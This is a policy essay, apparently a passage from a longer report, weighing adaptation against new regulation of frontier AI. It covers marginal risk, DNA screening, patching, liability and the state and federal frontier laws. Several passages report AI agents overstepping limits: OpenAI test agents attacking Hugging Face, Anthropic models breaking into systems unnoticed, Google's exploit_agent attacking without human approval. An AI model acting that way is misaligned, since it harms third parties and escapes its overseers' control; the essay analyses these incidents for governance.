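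Reputation also restrains only people and organizations that have one to lose. It can influence OpenAI or Anthropic, but not an anonymous attacker who wants people to die. That attacker is limited only by the difficulty of the attack and by any need for other people's approval or materials. Someone who uses an open-weight model to attack a poorly defended computer network may need no approval or materials from others, which leaves only the skills the model can't supply as a limit.

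## The case for relying on existing law and adaptation

Gaps in existing safeguards don't by themselves mean that governments should make new rules on AI. Protecting the targets of attacks may be easier than restricting AI, and a rule may do more harm than it prevents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known version of this argument.

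### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change work as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades and under the control of people and institutions. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

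The argument begins with the difference between what a model can do and what people do with it. Someone has to build a product on the model, and customers then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these steps to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that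 did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. This failure is a reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it counts against the claim that they already are, since the tool was used on patients with the fault still in it.

Advocates of adaptation want most protection against deliberate misuse to sit where attackers try to do harm, rather than in the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a filter on the model will block honest marketers or let fraudsters through. Spam filters and browser warnings work against a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

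Slow adoption doesn't help against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). Their argument about catastrophic misuse therefore depends on whether defences can keep up with attackers.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose a group trying to release a pathogen has a 1% chance of success using textbooks and the internet, and a 1.4% chance with a language model. A rule on the model can remove only the extra 0.4 percentage points. If a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, the model adds an expected loss of

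$$0.004 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$400\text{ million}$$

for each attempt. With one attempt a year, a rule that costs $1 billion a year in delayed research and compliance is a bad bargain. A check on orders for biological materials that stopped half of all attempts would reduce the chance from 1.4% to 0.7%. That is a bigger reduction than removing the model's entire contribution.

The rule may achieve even less if attackers have a substitute. If an open-weight model would give the group a 1.3% chance, restricting the better model lowers the group's chance by only 0.1 percentage points.

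But this way of counting can also make AI look safer than it is, because a model may increase the number of people who try. Five groups a year with a 1% chance each would produce 0.05 successful attacks on average. If a model raised the number of groups to ten and each group's chance to 1.4%, the average would be 0.14. The increase is 0.09, more than four times the 0.02 we would get by counting only the original five groups.

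The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose developers compare each model only with the previous one, and each raises the chance of success by two fifths. After five releases the chance is

$$1\% \times 1.4^5 \approx 5.4\%.$$

No single release looks alarming, but the cumulative risk has grown more than fivefold. Comparing a new model with those already available is the right way to decide whether to delay it. But a government deciding how much to spend on biosecurity should compare the present with a world without any of these models.

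Real estimates are also much less precise than 0.4 points, as the wide interval in the biology trial showed. This creates some tension in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They reject cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe because nobody has a comparable set of past events to estimate it from. A trial can measure how much a model helps a novice, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they will do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help even if the estimates are wrong.

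### Screening DNA orders

Most of those policies aim to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Unlike compensation, this requires work before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous, as a ban does.

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to order DNA from a company. The company can check the customer and compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes how this screening began as a voluntary industry practice and later became a subject of executive orders and bills in the United States, with similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. The industry supports putting screening requirements into law, presumably because companies that already screen don't want to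 lose customers to rivals that don't.

Comparing DNA sequences against a list can miss a dangerous one that resembles nothing on it. The US standard was therefore due to change on 13 October 2026 to require companies also to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days earlier, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

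The US policy also has a large gap because it covers only federally funded science, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Congress would have to act to cover everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). So screening, one of the most obvious alternatives to regulating AI models, would itself need a new law to cover everyone, though not one about AI.

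### Patching software before attackers arrive

AI can help find flaws in software and also write patches, the updates that repair them. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to The Hacker News' *Google's New AI Doesn't Just Find Vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 in November 2025, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

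Each patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw the patch fixes. In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent that did this around the clock. It wrote an attack for each flaw it found and launched it at websites that had not installed the patch, without a person's approval (Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*). NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or show that these attacks had produced the stolen data Google found on the same server.

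In August, researchers used language models to produce working attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, less than a day after its flaws became public. Four days later, an attacker probably using such models hit hundreds of organisations, according to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026).

Many organisations can't patch that quickly. The Hindustan Times editorial *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages* says they can take more than a month to fix software fully, though it gives no source. If organisations installed a patch at an even rate over 30 days, only $4/30$, or about 13%, would have it by the end of the fourth day. For 80% to have it by then, the rollout would have to finish within five days.

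Rushing patches also carries risks, because an untested patch can break the system it is meant to protect. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that experts and US officials suspected rushed patching after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November. The evidence is thin, since the organisations gave more ordinary explanations and the director of national intelligence told Congress there was no indication the outages were related (The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026)).

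Some equipment can't be patched. Hackers recently overheated refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets by logging into controllers that were open to the internet. Most of those controllers no longer receive security updates, so their owners have to disconnect or replace them.

If open-weight models match a new cyber ability within about 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, well-staffed companies have time to patch their systems and disconnect exposed equipment from the internet. A hospital probably can't replace all its old machines in that time, and Congress still had not extended DNA screening to everyone many months after Cotton introduced his bill. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay can help, and they think voluntary testing before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare.

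### How the 2026 incidents changed the argument

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reconsidered their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology. Many AI safety researchers had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with the many security specialists who saw it as a company's neglect of basic precautions. They argue that known methods of control (restrictions outside the model, such as limits on network access) would have prevented the attack. But they expect those methods to fail against more capable agents unless companies invest in better ones.

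Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, gives a similar explanation for other incidents during tests his firm oversaw. He says the firm set up the isolation controls incorrectly and fixed the problem the same day (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). His account is more credible because he admits his own firm's mistake, although it also suits the developers who hire the firm. Even if he is right, an ordinary mistake can cause serious harm when it releases a system that can break into other people's computers.

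Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

The error about companies' precautions is the most damaging to the case for existing safeguards. OpenAI could be sued, had a reputation to protect and could afford better controls, but it didn't use them. Narayanan and Kapoor now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Both are new safeguards aimed at AI, so they no longer defend existing law alone, if they ever did. They still oppose restricting who may build or release powerful models.

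Under the "continuity hypothesis", dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless, which gives people time to respond. Its proponents think it has held up, since the agents of 2026 caused a public outcry when they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

### What premature rules cost

Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to what they call extraordinary interventions. These restrict people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burden companies that didn't cause it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order against releasing a model might do all three. They support incident reporting, which is a much milder measure.

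The main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions. Criminals do use encryption, as officials feared, but the general public uses it too, and it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

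Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to help them analyse the attack. Motivated attackers may train their own models while law-abiding companies go without.

A rule written too early may also target the wrong risk. Classifying all AI in insurance as "high-risk", for example, would cover both a system that rejects claims and one that only turns scanned forms into text. According to a legal scholar's review on Jotwell, this objection does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

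Rules can also protect large companies from competition, because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. A $20 million testing programme would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $100 million in revenue 20%.

These are mostly predictions, and the frontier AI laws are too new to have tested them. The closest measurements come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that, within a week of that date, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues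 estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

The studies support the warnings about lost products and entrenched incumbents, but they don't measure what people gained in privacy. Some of the apps that left may have been the ones the law was meant to remove. The GDPR was also hardly premature, since companies had been tracking people online for about two decades. The results are therefore evidence about the economic harm from digital rules in general, but they provide little evidence about whether acting early makes that harm worse.

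Early rules can also help a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that small drones spread faster after the FAA set clear rules for them in 2016, because businesses then knew what was allowed.

### Harm that leaves no second chance

Adaptation relies on learning from mistakes. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, US regulators added new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. But nobody can undo a pandemic that has already killed millions of people, or recall an open-weight model from every computer that has a copy.

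This is the irreversibility reply, and it can justify acting before the evidence is complete. Suppose a restriction costs $5 billion a year, and in two years researchers will know whether a certain kind of model is dangerous. Keeping the restriction until then costs $10 billion. If it would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe that has a probability $p$ over those two years, it is worthwhile when

$$p \times \$1\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}, \qquad p > 1\%.$$

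If the restriction would only halve the chance of the catastrophe, the threshold is 2%. Waiting for proof is therefore a mistake if the danger is moderately likely, but the government still has to decide whether the probability is closer to 2% or 0.02%.

The calculation also assumes that the government will lift the restriction if the danger turns out to be small. Some restrictions, such as the cap on nuclear liability, last much longer than legislators planned. An expiry date would help, provided Congress doesn't keep extending it.

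Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis partly answers the concern that catastrophic harm is irreversible, because early warnings make it less likely that the first serious failure will be catastrophic. The hypothesis is more convincing for accidents than for misuse, because misuse may happen without a near miss beforehand. Even accidents can go unnoticed, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed.

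They also separate "speculative" risks, where the true risk might turn out to be zero, from risks like nuclear war. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, in the speculative group. They give the example of an asteroid that astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes using this category to give some risks lower priority. I think the asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers could wait only because they had seven years and a reliable way to find the answer, and neither is guaranteed for AI.

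Still, irreversibility is a reason to act early, but that action doesn't have to target AI models. A law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders would also be in place before an attack, and would work against an attacker who had never used AI.

### Who pays for adaptation

Governments may fail to provide the defences that are supposed to make restrictions unnecessary. In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from programmes at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US computer networks. The agency had already lost more than 1,000 employees since the administration took office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

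Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small companies to improve their systems. Restricting a few AI developers is politically easier, and the president may be able to do it alone. A critic can therefore reply that the realistic alternative to restrictions is very little action rather than well-funded adaptation.

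But a government that can't run a cybersecurity programme may be no better at licensing AI models. Spending on resilience also gives some protection when officials manage it badly, because each hospital that installs security patches is safer even if others don't. A restriction on models gives much less protection if one dangerous model is leaked or released.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument is about facts that people could investigate, such as how long leading developers stay ahead. A longer lead makes restrictions on their models more valuable.

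Another question is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. By mid-November 2026, companies and researchers had disclosed about 100,000 software flaws that year, more than twice the 2025 total, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. But attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, according to Infobae's account of Google's figures. These numbers don't measure damage, and they could all rise while people became safer if defenders were fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

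The evidence can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Eight months later Google announced exploit_agent. The two don't conflict, since they describe different periods, but a legislator who relied on Mandiant's assessment would have been badly prepared for exploit_agent.

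People also disagree about whether warnings will come before a catastrophe, and whether companies will act on them without being forced to. The 2026 incidents give reason to expect warnings, but OpenAI missed warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, which gives reason to doubt that companies will act on them voluntarily.

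## What new safeguards would add

Lawmakers can make companies pay for harm after they cause it or set safety rules beforehand. Shavell, the economist who analysed the judgment-proof problem, argued in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it may escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

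### Shavell's four tests

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does. A developer knows its own models better than an official does, and if it expects to pay for the harm they cause, it has a reason to act on what it knows. An official writing a rule may require a useless precaution or miss a good one. But government experts with classified knowledge of weapons can judge some of a model's answers better than its developer can, and an agency that receives reports from every developer may recognise a danger that each of them has seen only once.

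Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to favour regulation over liability, at least for the largest harms. The developer with $50 billion in the earlier examples has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion loss than a $50 billion one. A rule that requires a precaution can work even if the developer could never pay the damages.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours regulation. Suppose that developer runs a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and victims would manage to trace the harm and win only half the time. Its expected liability falls from $50 million a year to

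$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$25\text{ million}.$$

Halving the risk would save the company $12.5 million a year, a fortieth of the $500 million that society would gain. If an anonymous attacker used an open-weight model, the victims' chance of winning could be far below half.

Courts cost little until somebody sues, whereas an agency has to pay its inspectors even in years when nothing goes wrong. This is a strong reason to prefer lawsuits in an industry with thousands of small firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If supervising one of them costs $20 million a year, the money is well spent once it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by

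$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ trillion}} = 0.002\text{ percentage points},$$

which is a fiftieth of the developer's 0.1% risk.

Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines liability and regulation. For frontier AI, his criteria favour regulating the largest harms, provided that the regulator can find out what the developer knows. Most of the new laws are meant to give regulators access to that information.

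### What the new laws require

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk tests, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
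| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models developed or operated in New York; same revenue threshold for the main duties | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
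| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; strictest duties normally above $10^{25}$ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

This section takes its description of California's rules from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and of the EU's from the AI Act itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the final version of New York's law, which repealed and replaced an earlier version from 2025. The Illinois penalty figures come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

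The state laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer in California must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies dangerous abilities in its models, reduces the risks, protects the models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. A developer can also withdraw a commitment like Anthropic's former promise to pause by publishing the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

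SB 53 requires developers below its revenue threshold to publish a shorter report on each new model and to report critical incidents. But its penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under the law.

California legislators chose the narrow reporting rule that left out the Hugging Face attack when they amended the bill. They limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. New York later cut its maximum fines too, by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

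New York's law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This could help the law keep up with the technology, because officials can fill in some details without waiting for the legislature. Large developers pay towards the cost of oversight, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final law does not require audits or protect whistleblowers.

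The EU goes further than the states by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, not just describe their approach. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the Act would cover an experimental model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

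### A million dollars or 3% of turnover

Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. At that rate it takes in $1 million every 90 seconds. A fine of 3% of turnover would be

$$0.03 \times \$350\text{ billion} = \$10.5\text{ billion},$$

if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. California would need to prove 10,500 separate violations to reach the same amount. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, just at the states' threshold, the gap is much smaller. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of its revenue, and 3% would be $15 million.

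Suppose a company of Alphabet's size is considering breaking a promise to take a precaution that costs $300 million. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught, but a $10.5 billion fine would, as long as the company thought the chance of paying it was above about 3%.

However, regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest so far, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, was a little more than a quarter of the maximum. With a fine at a similar fraction of the AI Act's maximum, the company in the example would still keep its promise if it thought it had more than about a one in ten chance of being fined.

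Even a case that ends in a small fine could help victims in a much larger lawsuit. If California proved that a developer had broken its own safety framework, victims could use that finding as evidence of carelessness.

### What an auditor can find out

Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

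The audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. It can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but not whether that test was the right one, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence that this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own auditors to measure pollution. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

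The same reforms would suit AI audits but would not be enough. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and show that the first had lied, but if two auditors disagree about whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, there may be no measurement that settles it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate safety bill in July 2026, after splitting up their June draft. The bill keeps the draft's threshold for catastrophic harm but divides developers into tiers by money as well as computing power. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This definition would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which the states' revenue threshold would miss.

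Under the bill, large developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly audit. They would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt. They would therefore have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the assessor could see unredacted records at any time. The assessor would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which an Illinois audit does not do.

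But the bill's standard of adequacy is weak. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires enough precautions for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If $V$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $L$ the loss, the model passes when

$$V > pL.$$

Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the model passes under the bill's definition. Now suppose a $300 million precaution would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $5 billion. Leaving it out would be negligent under Judge Hand's test, which compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents, but the bill's definition wouldn't require it. Congress could fix this by basing the definition on whether each further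 precaution is worth its cost.

An assessor would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable fault, making the serious ones harder to pick out.

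The bill's process for staying up to date has a similar flaw. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power and money but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a model with the same abilities, so a new model could fall below the threshold even if it is as dangerous as older models above it.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. If the company with the $300 million precaution broke a rule for a year, it could owe $365 million, so it would do better to comply if it thought the chance of paying was above 82%. This is a much stronger incentive than a single $1 million fine, but weaker than the EU's maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size.

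### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas fines and audits leave a model in use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

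This power would apply during testing, when the Hugging Face attack began, but the Secretary would need to know about the danger in time. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so it could not have reported the danger to the government any earlier. The assessor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, which is quick for a dangerous model awaiting release but far too slow for agents already inside another company's network.

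Senate negotiators were working on a different plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

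In the hospital example, the patient's daughter first had to prove that the developer owed her father a duty of care. A statute could establish that duty, but the duty would help her only if the law let victims rely on it, which is unclear without the statute's text. A power to block releases would not cover internal testing, so by itself it would not have prevented the July attack.

### The dispute over state law

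The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. A federal *ceiling* prevents states from requiring more than Congress does, while a federal *floor* lets them add stricter rules.

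Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Rep. Scott Peters contrasting the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork." The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

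The group also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the label "AI legislation" is now applied to everything from deepfakes to biased decisions. Far fewer state laws address catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as substantially harmonized and calls them a de facto national standard. SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports, so developers could avoid some duplicate paperwork without Congress overriding state law.

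Opponents worry that preemption would limit what states can do. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety but thought it harmful overall because it would override state law.

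The July bill's audits and fines are mostly at least as strong as those of the three states, so a ceiling would weaken few existing protections. Its main drawback is that it would prevent states from passing stronger rules later. State legislatures have acted fastest so far, and California passed its frontier law in about nine months.

The White House has also pressured some states. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier models, which then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze in the House draft.

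### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would change its ceiling to a floor. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

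Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire when the new members take their seats in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Two of the Senate plan's three negotiators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, will also lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair when their party loses the majority.

President Trump can still veto a bill. On a panel before the election, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that Democrats would refuse to broadly preempt state laws and that Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that didn't (Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026)). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Another panellist thought a compromise might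 be possible if the preemption covered only safety testing.

### Which failures the measures address

| Failure | Laws already made | Federal proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Published frameworks, test summaries and audits | Assessors with access to unredacted records | Dangers that nobody tests for |
| Late detection | Incident reports within 72 hours or 15 days | Reports of lost control even without injury | Incidents the developer doesn't notice |
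| Weak incentives | State fines; 3% of turnover in the EU | Daily fines and a duty of care | Developers that promise little, where rules set no minimum |
| Inability to pay | None | None | Victims of the largest harms |
| Irreversible harm | EU power to withdraw a model | Emergency orders or blocked releases | Models that people have already copied |

Most obviously, the new safeguards don't ensure that developers can pay for the harm they cause. A developer could publish every report, pass every audit and still have only $50 billion to cover a $1 trillion loss. Covering the rest would take something like the shared liability or risk-based government fees described earlier. A fine of 3% of turnover doesn't compensate victims either, since the money goes to public budgets.

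Disclosure depends on what developers already know. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins only when it reviewed its records, so a disclosure deadline that starts on discovery did not start until then. Whistleblowers can help when a company knows about a danger and hides it. But SB 53's special protections for employees who report catastrophic dangers cover only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an agent using the internet without permission would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

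Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a rule works better the more precisely legislators identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. By that standard, the frontier laws are well targeted at accidents during testing, which only the developer can prevent, but less so at biological attacks, where a DNA supplier may be able to stop an attacker the developer doesn't know about.

### What medicines, aircraft and reactors show

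In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it. The most famous success of such checks was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. A company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The application was still pending when doctors abroad discovered the harm. The United States had few cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

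In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective, not just safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since new drugs also became rarer in Britain. His finding is a warning about demanding too much proof, but it concerns proof of effectiveness, which none of the AI proposals requires.

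Aviation shows the value of learning from small failures. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report near misses, usually without punishment for honest mistakes. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Reporting was one cause of this record, along with better engines and training. By contrast, SB 53's rule on lost control applies only after a death or injury.

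Aviation also shows how a regulator can depend too much on the company it oversees. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand a flight control program that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded every US 737 MAX for 20 months. It could do so because it knew where each plane was, whereas nobody has a list of the computers that hold copies of an open-weight model.

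Nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, have a way to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. Engineers list the ways a reactor's equipment can fail, use past experience to estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures. If a plant needs only one of its two backup generators, and each fails to start one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

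Even this mature method can be badly wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at once. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the cores of five power reactors, and reactors worldwide have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. That gives

$$\frac{5}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{4{,}000},$$

or two and a half times the American benchmark. The comparison is rough, because most of those reactors were not under American rules, but it shows that experience can correct the estimates.

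### The missing tests

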